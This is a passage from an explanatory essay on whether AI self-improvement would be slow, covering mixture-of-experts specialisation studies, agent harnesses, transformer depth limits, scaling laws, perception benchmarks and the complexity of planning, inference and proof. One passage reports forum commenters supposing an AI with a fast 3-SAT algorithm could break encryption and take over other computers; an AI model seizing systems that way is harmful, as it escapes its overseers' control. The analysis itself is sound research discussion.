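*SAE Interprets MoE* (Zhuo, Zhang et al., 2026) examined Qwen3-30B-A3B, a smaller open model with 128 experts per layer. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's output as a combination of a few "features" out of about a million. Each feature tends to respond to one recognisable thing, such as the condition that ends a loop in a program. Since the layer's output is a weighted sum of what the experts produce, the researchers could calculate how much each expert contributed to each feature. In layer 30, 62% of the features had exactly one expert that supplied a fifth or more of their activity.

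GPT-5.5 then described a sample of the features that each expert dominated. For one expert, 87% of the sampled features concerned the programming language Java, compared with 2% of features from the other experts. A second expert covered web pages and a third covered geometry. Expert 72 had two themes, computer algorithms and muscular fitness.

When GPT-5.5 sorted all 128 experts into groups, 28 fell under computing and 20 under mathematics and reasoning. Another 36 dealt with features of text rather than academic subjects, such as punctuation, document structure, and names. Only one expert's label mentioned art, and it also covered animals. Zhuo and colleagues suspect that the proportions follow the amounts of each kind of text in the training data, which the model's developer has not disclosed. They studied only one model, and an AI wrote the labels. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) labelled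 hundreds of experts using a different method and reached a similar view in *The Expert Strikes Back*. They found that experts do small tasks, such as closing brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, seem to contradict this. They gave three models multiple-choice questions from 57 school and professional subjects, grouped into nine fields, and recorded which experts the routers preferred. The preferred experts were nearly the same in every field. On average, about 87% of the experts preferred in either of two fields were preferred in both. In some layers, a "standing committee" of two to five experts received most of the routing weight, up to 70%.

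The team then switched off the committee in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, one of the three models, one layer at a time. The model's share of correct answers fell from 39% to between 3% and 12%, depending on the layer, and the share of questions it left unanswered rose from 3% to between 36% and 38%. Random guessing among four options would get 25% right, so the damage probably went beyond lost knowledge and disrupted the process of answering. Wang and colleagues did not test switching off the same number of other experts, so it is hard to say how much more the committee matters than other experts do.

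Their measure may also exaggerate the overlap, because they normally recorded the router's preferences at the last token of each question, and multiple-choice questions tend to end in similar ways whatever their subject.

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, explain how both results could be right. They looked at neurons, the single units inside experts, in six models. Their texts covered chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese and code, in both free writing and multiple-choice formats. For each kind of text, they took two sets of documents and, for each set, listed the 6.25% of neurons that added most to the layer's output. Two lists shared 58% to 74% of their neurons if they came from the same kind of text, and 15% to 24% if they came from different kinds. Lists chosen at random would share about 6%.

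Format also mattered. When the content was the same, the lists from free writing and from multiple choice overlapped by only 35%, which supports the suspicion about Wang and colleagues' measure.

The neurons for a given subject were spread over several experts that also contained neurons for other subjects, although 13% to 23% of the experts held most of the neurons exclusive to a subject. Routers sent somewhat more of that subject's tokens to those experts. So neurons in these models specialise by subject, but the boundaries of the experts match that specialisation only loosely, which is also true of regions of the cortex.

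### Designed architectures

Some researchers prefer to choose the modules in advance. The best-known proposal is Yann LeCun's, in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). A perception module estimates the current state of the world. An actor proposes a sequence of actions, a world model predicts the states that would follow, and a cost module scores how bad those states would be. The actor revises the sequence to lower the predicted cost, carries out the first action or two, and starts again. A short-term memory stores states and costs, and a "configurator" adjusts the other modules to suit the task. In familiar situations, the actor can also respond directly to the perception module's output, without planning.

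This is close to the sceptics' picture of a mind, in which perception takes little computation and search takes a lot. But LeCun divides the system by function, not by subject. He suggests a single world model that the configurator sets up for each task, so that what the model learns in one task can help in others. A better world model would then improve every plan the system made. The modules would also be hard to replace individually. If perception and the world model learn together, the world model comes to depend on how perception encodes things, and an engineer who replaced one would probably have to retrain the other.

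*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) proposes a different layout, in which a language model is connected to a working memory and long-term stores for past events, facts and skills. In each cycle, the system proposes possible actions, evaluates them, selects one and carries it out. The names of the parts come from psychology. An engineer could replace one memory store with another, but the same language model may both propose and evaluate actions, so the system can have far fewer separate abilities than named parts.

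### What agents consist of in late 2026

Working agents are usually simpler than these plans. A program called a harness sends the task to a language model. The model's output may contain a tool call, a request to search the web, open a page or run a command. The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the model produces a final answer. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking sets new agentic reasoning records* describes a late-2025 agent that cycled through thinking, searching, browsing and programming in this way, and solved one advanced mathematics problem with 23 rounds of reasoning and tool calls.

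Tools add a lot to a model's performance. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, Kimi K3 scores 43.5% alone and 56% with tools. On ZeroBench, a set of difficult visual puzzles, being able to run Python code raises its score from 23% to 41%.

The model learns to use the tools through training. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2 Thinking*, that model learned to mix reasoning with tool calls and can make 200 to 300 calls in a row while staying coherent, whereas earlier models degraded after 30 to 50. The tools in these agents are modules in the programmer's sense, and the language model that chooses among them is the general dispatcher that Fodor thought a mind made of modules would need.

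### Changing one part alone

Agents are the easiest of these systems to take apart, because their components exchange ordinary text. In Moonshot's tests, Kimi K3 scored 72.9 on the company's coding benchmark with Moonshot's own harness and 73.7 with Anthropic's Claude Code. On another benchmark, DeepSWE, changing the harness moved the score from 67.5 to 67.3. Changing the model had a much larger effect. With Claude Code as the harness, scores on Moonshot's benchmark ranged from 64.2 for GLM-5.2 to 76.9 for Claude Fable 5. These were all good harnesses, and a bad one could lower scores more. Still, even when every part of a system is replaceable, most of its ability can come from one part, and then improving the others one by one achieves little.

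Parts that engineers design into a system vary more in how easily they can be improved separately. AlphaGo Zero's search program can run for longer without any change to the network. Kimi K3's image encoder has 401 million parameters, about one part in 7,000 of the model, so making it ten times larger would add little to the model's total size. But the rest of the network was trained to use this particular encoder's outputs, and would need more training to benefit from another.

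The specialists that training produces are the hardest parts to change separately. An engineer can't take a better Java expert built elsewhere and install it in layer 30, because its output has to combine with those of the other experts the router picks, in a form that later layers were trained to use. Removing parts of a model is easier. When Zhou and colleagues deleted the least important quarter of the neurons in the experts, the models kept 91% to 98% of their performance. But these neurons mattered little for any subject, so deleting them is not the same as removing one skill.

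Moonshot came closer to doing that when it trained Kimi K3.1 Pro without cybersecurity data to limit misuse. Metro Libre reports that the final model solved 81% of the problems on a hard security test, compared with 90.5% for a version without the restrictions. The model kept most of the ability, presumably because security work draws on general programming skill that the company wanted to keep.

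Improvements spread in the same way. The Tribune's *Chinas Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that the company made the new version by using far more computing power in the later stages of training, and that the model improved at coding, 3D design and financial research. Its score on one long coding test rose from about 56% to 61%. This fits the prediction that abilities will tend to advance together. But Moonshot also says it worked on performance in hundreds of application areas, so choosing training tasks may still involve some of the painstaking, field-by-field effort that sceptics expect.

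Spreading the experts over more machines may let the owner serve more users, but it does not make a model more capable. Whether engineers divide the 896 experts in each of Kimi K3's layers among 8, 16 or 32 processors, the router still picks 16 of them for each token. The processors must also combine their results before the next layer can start. *Joint Effects of GPU Server Topology, Parallelism, and Congestion Control* (2026) finds that communication took 89% of the running time on average in 192 simulated set-ups of this model.

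## Components that answer in a fixed number of steps

The first half of the sceptics' second premise is that some modules of a human-level AI, usually perception and simple recall, already run near their maximum efficiency. "Efficient" could mean that a component answers quickly, or that its answers have little room to improve. The sceptics' argument requires both senses to hold, because a component that is fast but often wrong might still gain a lot from a bigger computer.

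### Recognition in a hundred steps

People recognise a familiar face or word in roughly half a second. A neuron can change state only 100 to 1,000 times a second, according to a philosophy page from the University of Hong Kong. At 200 changes a second, half a second allows about 100 changes in a row. Cognitive scientists call this estimate the 100-step rule. It implies that recognition has a small serial depth, meaning that the longest chain of steps that must happen one after another is short.

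The same page gives two objections to arguments from the rule. The first is that the number of steps depends on what counts as one. For example, pressing a "print" button is a single step for the user and many for the machine. So the resemblance between 100 neural steps and the 93 layers of Kimi K3 may mean very little. The second is that people have used the rule against conventional AI programs, wrongly assuming that such programs must do one thing at a time. This second objection doesn't affect the conclusion about serial depth.

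Recognition can take few steps because most of it consists of small checks that can run at the same time. In a network that recognises faces, the early layers can look for edges in every patch of the picture at once. Later layers combine the edges into shapes such as eyes, and the last ones compare the arrangement with faces from training. Recalling a word can also take few steps, because the association between "the capital of France" and "Paris" is already in the weights and a single pass only has to retrieve it.

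There is some direct evidence that a fixed number of steps is enough for object recognition. O'Reilly et al. note in *Recurrent processing during object recognition* that models based on the first sweep of signals through the brain's visual areas can solve reasonably challenging versions of the problem.

This speed requires a great many neurons working in parallel. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated that a robot would need a billion instructions per second to match one retina, which detects about a million edges and movements ten times a second. He put a person's capacity for general-purpose calculation at less than one instruction per second. By these estimates, perception uses far more computation than mental arithmetic, and is fast only because so much of the work happens at once.

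A forward pass also takes a lot of computation. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates that a transformer does about two arithmetic operations per weight for each token, plus a usually smaller amount that depends on the length of the text. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion weights for each token, so it does about 200 billion operations per token.

### What one pass can compute

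Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that a single pass through a transformer, which has fixed depth, can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰.

TC⁰ is defined using circuits, which are networks of simple gates that take in 0s and 1s. A threshold gate counts the 1s among its inputs and compares the count with a fixed number. For example, an "at most three" gate that receives 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 outputs 0, because there are four 1s. A problem is in TC⁰ if circuits of these gates can solve it with a fixed number of layers and a number of gates that grows only polynomially with input size. The proof assumes that the numbers inside the transformer have a few more digits when the input is longer. This can make the transformer more powerful than real models, which use a fixed number of digits.

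One problem that probably lies outside the class is working out the final order of a row of five differently coloured cups after a list of shuffles. Each shuffle rearranges the row in a stated way. Two successive shuffles are equivalent to a single shuffle, so you can combine the list in pairs. A list of 128 shuffles becomes 64, then 32, and after seven rounds only one is left. Each doubling of the list adds a round, so a network that works this way and has a fixed number of layers will have too few for a long enough list. Most complexity theorists believe that no method avoids the extra rounds, but nobody has proved it.

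In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested small transformers on a version with 60 possible shuffles and lists of 8 to 128 shuffles. Models that learned to write down the running result after every shuffle solved lists of every length. When the researchers erased these notes before the model answered, accuracy fell to chance (1 in 60). Models that had never learned to take notes could handle short lists but failed on longer ones, though deeper networks could handle longer lists than shallower ones.

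The theorem applies to inputs that grow without limit, so it implies little about any particular size. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), Merrill and Sabharwal calculate what transformers of realistic depth can do. With 32 layers, a transformer can determine which points are connected in a network of up to 128 points. With 80 layers, the limit is 2.1 billion points, so each doubling of the number of points requires only two more layers. These results show that suitable weights exist, but training may fail to find them. In the paper's experiments on a related problem, however, the depth that training needed was close to the prediction.

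Adding layers therefore extends what one pass can do far more efficiently than adding units to each layer, because the width would have to grow faster than any polynomial to match the effect of extra layers. This supports the sceptics, since running extra machines side by side adds width but not depth.

### What written steps add

A language model can get around the limit by writing intermediate steps before it answers. Each token it writes becomes part of the input to the next pass, so writing a thousand tokens of intermediate steps gives it a thousand passes in succession.

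Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) show in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that how much writing out steps helps depends on how the number of steps grows with the length of the input. If it grows only logarithmically, the model gains very little. If it grows in proportion to the length, the model can follow any process with a fixed number of possible states, including the cups. If the number of steps can be any polynomial, the model can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time. Those aren't known to include the NP-hard problems, and Merrill and Sabharwal add that running a large model for so many passes is probably impractical.

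The content of the written steps is essential. A model could instead put blank tokens before its answer and process them all at once on parallel hardware. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) finds that this "padding" makes the computation wider, while running the same layers repeatedly makes it deeper. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) finds that, across many design variations, padded models stay within TC⁰, or within a weaker class if their numbers have a fixed length. Written steps are more powerful than either padding or repeated layers, but the model must produce them one at a time.

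He and colleagues also erased the written reasoning of open models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights as they solved mathematics problems. Accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the sentences did not reduce accuracy, but shuffling the individual tokens reduced it as much as erasing everything. Nobody knows the best possible one-pass score on these problems, so the drop may be so large partly because the models had learned to depend on written reasoning and could have learned to manage with less.

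These results blur the sceptics' division between fast and slow modules. In a language model, the same network recalls a word in one pass and works through a proof in ten thousand, and better training can improve both.

### What more hardware buys

Extra computers let a fixed network, such as one that labels photographs, process more inputs, but they don't make it more accurate. For more accuracy, its owner has to train a larger network, and researchers have measured how much this helps.

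They usually measure it by the loss, which is low when the model gives a high probability to the token that actually comes next. Technically it is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is that probability. Kaplan and colleagues trained many language models of different sizes and found that the loss *L* fell as a small power of the training compute *C*, when they divided the compute well between a larger model and more training:

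*L* ∝ *C*^(−0.05)

Using a thousand times the compute divides the loss by 1000^0.05, or about 1.4. A model with a loss of 2 typically gives the correct token a probability of 14%, and dividing the loss by 1.4 raises this to 24%. Halving the loss would take about a million times the compute.

This law is now mostly of historical interest. It has no lower limit, though nobody can predict text perfectly, and Kaplan and colleagues wrote that the trend would have to flatten eventually. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, fit a law with a floor, *L*₀, below which the loss can't fall:

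*L* = *L*₀ + *c* / *C*^(1/6)

Multiplying the compute by a thousand now divides the part of the loss above the floor by about 3.2. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) also fits a power law only to the loss above a floor. The table compares the two laws for a model that starts with a loss of 2, using an invented floor of 1.5.

| Training compute | Loss under the 2020 law | Loss under the 2026 law |
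|---|---|---|
| 1× | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 10× | 1.78 | 1.84 |
| 1,000× | 1.42 | 1.66 |
| 1,000,000× | 1.00 | 1.55 |

The two curves start with similar slopes, so both can fit the same experiments over a limited range. They separate further out, where the older law's curve falls below the floor.

Researchers disagree about whether the exponent can improve. Liu and Gore hypothesize that general features of transformers and their training determine it, so better designs and data would change only the constant *c*, but they say this needs more testing. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) instead predict the exponent for data scaling from the statistics of the text, and their predictions match small models trained on two collections of text. If they are right, the returns could be better or worse for other kinds of data.

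Training time would also matter to a newly built AI with access to many computers. The 2020 law is surprisingly favourable to a fast explosion in this respect. Under it, most of the extra compute should go to a larger model and larger batches of text, so a thousand times the compute needs only about 1.2 times as many successive training steps. Later work undermined this recipe. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) reproduced it by copying the original batch size and training schedule, but the usual advice since DeepMind's Chinchilla experiments has been to increase the model and the data equally. A thousandfold increase in compute then means about 32 times as much data and, with the same batch size, about 32 times as many steps, though larger batches can reduce the number of steps. Liu and Gore think the number of steps limits training more than the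 amount of data does.

Small improvements in loss can still matter a great deal. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) reports a loss on the company's own test data of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for its latest models. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, GPT-4 could make good use of written reasoning, and the latest models have transformed work in mathematics and cybersecurity. Nobody knows how low loss can go, but according to Mint's *Explained*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects smaller reductions in loss to bring larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the minimum.

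However, ability can rise while the loss barely changes. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study with Sam McCandlish, compared OpenAI's figures with an index of overall ability. As IT之家 reports in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but score 127 and 149 on the index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than either but scores 137. The difference comes largely from further training that teaches models to reason at length. The scaling laws describe how slowly one part of a system improves, so they can't by themselves show that the whole system improves slowly.

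### Whether perception is finished

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) found in *Humanity’s First Exam* that AI's remaining mistakes are mostly about perception rather than reasoning, which suggests that perception is not yet solved. Their 544 questions are easy for people. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

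The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try. When the researchers required consistent success across repeated tries and close variants of a question, the average fell to 86%. Errors in visual perception made up 73% of all wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with them than with errors involving text and symbols.

The 73% doesn't show how often perception fails in ordinary use. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries, and if the failure would look absurd to a person. This favours questions that expose models' odd weaknesses. The weakness is also shrinking, since Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* describes significant progress on the exam over six months. But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that perception has little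 room to improve. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, also finds consistent weaknesses, in tasks from reading text to tracking objects.

Models are already better than people at some visual tasks. *FlowBench* (2026) contains questions about a scene after an imagined movement. People correctly answered 87% of questions that compared objects, such as which was closer, but only 71% of those that required a distance in centimetres. The best models did better than people at judging distances. People and models answered different sets of questions, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that "human-level perception" is a collection of abilities that improve at different rates.

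Some of the exam's questions may also require looking more than once. A person usually counts mugs by looking at them one after another, and finding the third letter of each word also takes several looks. The 100-step rule was not meant to cover such tasks. A model that reasons at length in words about a picture may be working from an inaccurate initial reading of the image, which would explain why the extra reasoning helps so little. Kimi K3 did much better on visual puzzles when it could run Python code, perhaps because code allows a model to enlarge or measure part of an image. If so, perception includes a slow, serial part, and extra computing at the time of use can improve it if the system can re-examine the image.

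## Reasoning as hard search

The second half of premise 2 is about reasoning. Sceptics hold that planning, weighing evidence and finding proofs are search problems in which each gain takes much more computation than the last, so a human-level AI could only approximate solutions and would gain little from more computers. Computer scientists have proved that all three tasks are hard in general, but their theorems are about the worst cases. Most of the disagreement is about how far the theorems apply to the cases a working system meets.

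### How hard the three tasks are

The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. NP contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, such as Sudoku. Nobody knows whether the two classes are the same, though most computer scientists think they are not. Sometimes a problem that looked hard turns out to be easy. MIT Technology Review's *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science* (2021) gives the example of testing whether a number is prime, which researchers had known to be in NP since the mid-1970s but did not show to be in P until 2002.

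A problem is NP-complete if it is NP-hard and belongs to NP. The standard example is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any setting of yes-or-no variables makes every clause in a list true. Each clause has up to three variables, as in "A or B or not C". A fast method for 3-SAT would give fast methods for every problem in NP.

In the simplest formal version of planning, the world is a list of facts that are true or false, each action requires some facts and changes others, and a plan is a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. Bylander proved in 1994 that deciding whether any plan exists is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time, and it includes all of NP. Planning can be this hard because even the shortest plan may have exponentially many steps. If plans are limited to polynomial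 length, the problem becomes NP-complete.

Accepting a longer plan doesn't make planning easier in general, because finding any plan at all is already hard, but it does help with some kinds of task. Suppose a robot arm has to rearrange stacks of blocks, one block at a time. Finding the shortest plan is NP-hard, but the robot can put every misplaced block on the table and then build the required stacks. This moves each misplaced block at most twice, and any plan has to move it at least once, so the plan is never more than twice as long as the shortest one.

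AI researchers often represent uncertain knowledge as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each event depends directly on a few others, as symptoms depend on diseases. Cooper proved in 1990 that calculating exact probabilities in these networks is NP-hard. This is because a 3-SAT formula can be represented as a network in which each variable is a fair coin toss and a final event happens if every clause is true. With *n* variables, that event's probability is the number of solutions divided by 2ⁿ, so calculating it exactly means counting the solutions.

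It is easy to estimate that probability roughly. If you simulate the network 10,000 times and count how often the event happens, you will usually be within one percentage point. But reasoning normally starts from evidence, and if the evidence is very unlikely, almost none of the simulated runs will match it. Dagum and Luby proved in 1993 that estimating a probability given evidence is NP-hard for any guaranteed error below 0.5, which is the error you can guarantee by always answering "50%".

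No algorithm can decide for every mathematical statement whether it has a proof. Deciding whether a statement has a proof of at most *n* symbols is NP-complete, if *n* counts as the size of the problem. Some limits don't depend on whether P equals NP. For example, an algorithm can settle every statement in the elementary theory of the real numbers. *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) cites a 1974 result by Fischer and Rabin that any such algorithm needs, in the worst case, time at least exponential in the statement's length.

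| Task | Exact answer | Approximate answer | An easy special case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | PSPACE-complete, or NP-complete for plans of polynomial length | No easier in general, since finding any plan is hard | Stacking blocks in at most twice the fewest moves |
| Probabilistic inference | As hard as counting the solutions of a 3-SAT formula | NP-hard for any error below 0.5, given evidence | Networks without loops |
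| Proofs of at most *n* symbols | NP-complete | In standard systems of propositional logic, estimating the shortest proof's length to within any fixed factor is NP-hard | Formulas with two variables per clause |

So the sceptics are right that these tasks are hard and that accepting an approximate answer doesn't always make them easier. The last column shows how often the cases that matter are easy, which the theorems leave open.

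### What a thousand times the hardware buys

If each added yes-or-no choice doubles the time a search takes, a thousand times the hardware allows only about ten more choices in the same time. But NP-hardness doesn't imply doubling. With the best methods for 3-SAT, the worst-case time has long grown by a factor of only about 1.31 for each added variable, and the gain from hardware depends heavily on this factor.

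| Each added choice multiplies the time by | Choices added by 1,000 times the hardware |
|---|---|
| 2 | 10 |
| 1.31 | 26 |
| 1.1 | 72 |
| 1.01 | 694 |

Most complexity theorists have assumed that for 3-SAT the factor could not come arbitrarily close to 1. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed this in 1999 as the Exponential Time Hypothesis. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a result that would refute it. *Another AI Breakthrough*, by the blogger twyman, describes a new method for 3-SAT with a proof checked by the program Lean. With this method, the post reports, the work still grows enormously with the size of the problem, but much more slowly than by doubling. Impagliazzo and Paturi were leading an expert review of the result at the time. The method may have so much fixed overhead that nobody will use it. But if the result stands, the steep curve in the sceptics' argument was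 partly due to the algorithms known at the time.

### Hard problems inside self-improvement

In a long-running exchange on LessWrong, some participants doubted that a sudden intelligence explosion would happen, because an AI would face NP-hard problems while improving itself. For example, laying out circuits involves a version of the delivery driver's problem, and allocating memory involves graph colouring.

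Both examples are easier than they sound, for different reasons. A machine that drills holes in a circuit board needs a short route between them. Because the board is flat and the distances are straight-line distances, an algorithm can find a route within any chosen percentage of the shortest length in polynomial time.

Compilers, the programs that translate code for a processor, face a graph colouring problem when they assign values to registers, the processor's few fastest storage slots. Two values that a program needs at the same time can't share a register. If each value is a point and lines join the values that conflict, assigning registers means colouring the points so that joined points differ, with one colour per register. For arbitrary graphs, even very roughly approximating the fewest colours needed is NP-hard. But a compiler can first rewrite the code so that its conflicts always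 form a special kind of graph, which it can colour with the fewest colours in linear time. This removes only part of the difficulty, because deciding which values to move to slower memory is still hard.

Commenters on *The Curve of Capability*, a forum essay about returns to computing power, disagreed about whether P versus NP matters to an intelligence explosion. One put the chance that P differs from NP at about 97%, and thought an explosion was most likely if P equals NP and a practical fast algorithm exists. With such an algorithm, an AI could break most encryption, take over other computers and design better circuits. Another replied that a person with the algorithm could do much the same within weeks, so the danger would not be specific to AI. A third thought P versus NP had nothing to do with an explosion, because an AI doesn't need to solve worst-case problems to become dangerous.

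Yampolskiy, in *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*, draws a stronger conclusion. If P and NP differ, he argues, some problems will only ever have approximate solutions, and any improvement in those solutions will come from extra hardware and not from higher intelligence. The second part doesn't follow. Two programs can both be unable to solve a problem exactly, and one can still find far better approximations on the same machine, because it uses better heuristics. Improvements in method can also be much larger than improvements in hardware. A commenter on *The Curve of Capability* gives the example of RSA-129, a 129-digit number published in 1977 as a factoring challenge. One estimate was that it would take about 10¹⁵ years to factor, but people did it in 1994 with new algorithms. (Factoring is probably not NP-hard, so this is an example of a problem that people believed to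 be harder than it was.)

Yampolskiy also offers a short proof that a program can't deliberately improve itself. Suppose a program can't solve some problem, then changes its own code and solves it. The change was part of the solution, so the program could solve the problem all along, which is a contradiction. The same argument would show that nobody can learn to play the piano. It fails because it uses "can solve" both for what a program can do now and for what it could do eventually.

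The difficulty of testing gives Yampolskiy better grounds for doubt. According to Rice's theorem, no algorithm can determine for every possible program whether it has some interesting property, such as being intelligent. Yampolskiy notes that an AI testing programs of its own design can avoid this problem, but it would still have to judge whether a program that got better at chess and worse at poker had improved. It might also have to measure intelligence greater than its own.

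### Ordinary cases and good-enough answers

*Complexity no Bar to AI* replies to these arguments at greatest length. The most important reply is that worst cases are unusual. The paper cites a program by Rintanen that turns planning problems into satisfiability problems. One of these, about scheduling satellites, had about 20 million variables, so the number of possible settings has about six million digits. The program found a plan in 14.5 seconds, not counting the translation, and never had to undo a choice. Very hard cases do arise when people design them, as in encryption, but problems in engineering and science usually have structure that a good method can exploit.

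The second reply is that approximate answers are usually enough. Researchers have found the exact shortest tour of 85,900 points, and by 2007 they had a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest. Eliminating the last fraction of a percent can take enormous amounts of computing, and few users need that much precision.

This reply also supports the sceptics' case. If existing methods come within 0.05% of the best possible route, a far more intelligent system can't find a much better one. So an AI may make little progress on a task because it is too hard or because existing solutions are already nearly optimal. An AI can improve quickly only if there are many important tasks where current answers are poor but better methods exist.

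Engineers can also change the problem. A robot that has trouble navigating a warehouse can follow barcodes on the floor, and a self-driving car can measure distances with a laser instead of working them out from pictures.

The essay adds that complexity theory ignores constant factors. Two systems can use the same kind of algorithm while one runs thousands or millions of times faster because of better code and specialised chips. The benefit depends on how quickly the cost grows with the size of the problem. A system that is a million times faster can handle a problem 1,000 times larger if the cost is *n*², but only about 20 more choices if the cost doubles with each one. The sceptics' argument still holds against this reply when the cost grows exponentially and there is no good approximation.

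Small advantages can also have large effects. In 2016 the best chess program had a rating of 3,358, compared with a peak of about 2,882 for Magnus Carlsen. That gap gives the program an expected score of 94% in a single game. If it had an independent 94% chance of winning each game, it would win 99.8% of five-game matches. An investor who earns one percentage point more each year than everyone else will eventually be much richer. But these examples are mostly about competition, where an AI only has to beat its rivals. Predicting how fast an AI improves itself requires knowing how quickly its designs get better in absolute terms, which its win rate doesn't measure.

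The last reply is that people face the same limits. Deciding who can win from a given Go position on a large enough board is at least as hard as any problem in PSPACE, yet programs play Go far better than people do. *Complexity no Bar to AI* points out that brains also seem to get diminishing returns from more neurons. A cat has nearly 11 times as many neurons as a mouse but isn't obviously 11 times as clever. A human has 113 times as many as a cat, and the human brain changed the world despite these apparent diminishing returns.

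These replies refute the claim that computational complexity keeps AI close to human ability. They are weaker against the claim that progress will be slow, because they don't establish how fast AI will improve.

### Whether better minds are harder to design

Ramez Naam's model does give rates. In it, self-improvement levels off because minds get steeply harder to design. Passages quoted in *Complexity no Bar to AI* show him comparing this difficulty to simulating molecules, which is still hard even though chemists have trillions of times more computing power per dollar than in the 1950s. Even the fastest and least accurate methods take time proportional to the square of the problem's size. Naam thinks designing intelligence could easily be as hard, or exponentially hard.

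The exact rate at which difficulty grows makes little difference in his model. Under the square law, successive generations level off at an intelligence of 4. If difficulty instead grows exponentially, as *e* to the power of intelligence, the generations have intelligence 1, 2, 2.7, 3.0 and so on, levelling off at about 3.1.

*Complexity no Bar to AI* replies that an AI can't end up with a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself, as in Naam's first example, because it could copy itself. The essay's more important objection is that Naam holds the amount of computing fixed. Suppose that each generation has twice as much hardware as the last, and that an AI can do design work in proportion to its intelligence multiplied by its hardware. Under the square law, the generations then have intelligence 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Under the exponential law, intelligence also keeps rising, but the gain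 per generation eventually shrinks towards about 0.7.

Multiplying intelligence by hardware in this way assumes that extra hardware is useful to the whole system, which premise 3 denies. So Naam's model can't be evidence for premise 3. It shows that self-improvement would level off if premise 3 were true and his difficulty curve were right. Naam's own example of protein folding is a reason for caution about such curves. Standard models of folding are NP-hard, but in 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the structures of many proteins accurately, after learning from structures biologists had already worked out.

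### An easy module and a hard one

The forum essay *Computation complexity of AGI design* also argues that designing a mind is hard, and divides intelligence into two modules to explain how evolution managed it. It treats designing a human-level AI as a search for a program that scores high on a hypothetical measure of intelligence, and conjectures that the computation this search requires grows exponentially with the program's length. There are about a thousand programs that are 10 bits long, but more than 10³⁰⁰ that are 1,000 bits long.

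If that is right, evolution should have failed too. The essay argues that evolution was extraordinarily lucky. In an infinite universe, such luck happens somewhere, and only the beings that result from it can ask how it happened. But lucky steps should be spread fairly evenly over the history of life, whereas human intelligence seems to have developed in a burst after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

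The two modules reconcile these ideas. Natural selection can improve the easy module, E, step by step, while the hard module, H, appeared by chance. Before H appeared, our ancestors had a crude version of E and a rough heuristic, *h*, that did H's job badly and only for a narrow range of problems. Once H replaced *h*, natural selection quickly adapted E to work with it. According to the essay, engineers could copy H from the brain and improve E, but they could not find a better H.

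"Hard" means something different here than in premise 2. H is hard to find but might take little compute to run, while the sceptics' hard modules take a lot of compute to run. So if the essay is right, an AI would be limited in how far it could improve its own software, even if perception and reasoning both gained a lot from extra hardware.

Several commenters objected to the conjecture. One pointed out that a problem can be exponentially hard in general and still manageable at the size that matters, and the essay's author agreed that human-level AI might be feasible for this reason. Another criticised the essay's measure of difficulty, which adds the length of a program that produces the AI to the logarithm of its running time. The logarithm makes time almost irrelevant, since a search lasting 2¹⁰⁰ years would add only about 160 bits, far less than the length of the program. The author later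 called the essay's treatment of luck "unforgivably oversimplified".

The history of AI since then is a further problem. Engineers made progress by training networks, which improves the weights gradually, rather than by copying a hard module from the brain or searching blindly through programs. This is how Moonshot AI could find useful values for all 2.8 trillion of Kimi K3's weights in a space far too large to search exhaustively. A defender of the two modules could say that H is whatever these networks still lack, but H would then explain less and less as the networks improve.

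*The Curve of Capability* gives a similar account of human evolution but reaches a different conclusion. Our ancestors' brains grew only about threefold over five or six million years, but human abilities changed enormously. The essay explains that apes already had excellent perception, movement and social reasoning and lacked only symbolic thought, so adding it was enough to cause the change. It argues that this can't happen with AI, because people are working on every ability at once and no highly developed system lacks only one part. This is a stronger argument for gradual progress than the one about luck, because it doesn't assume that any module is impossible to improve.

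### Whether a machine can learn to think like a person

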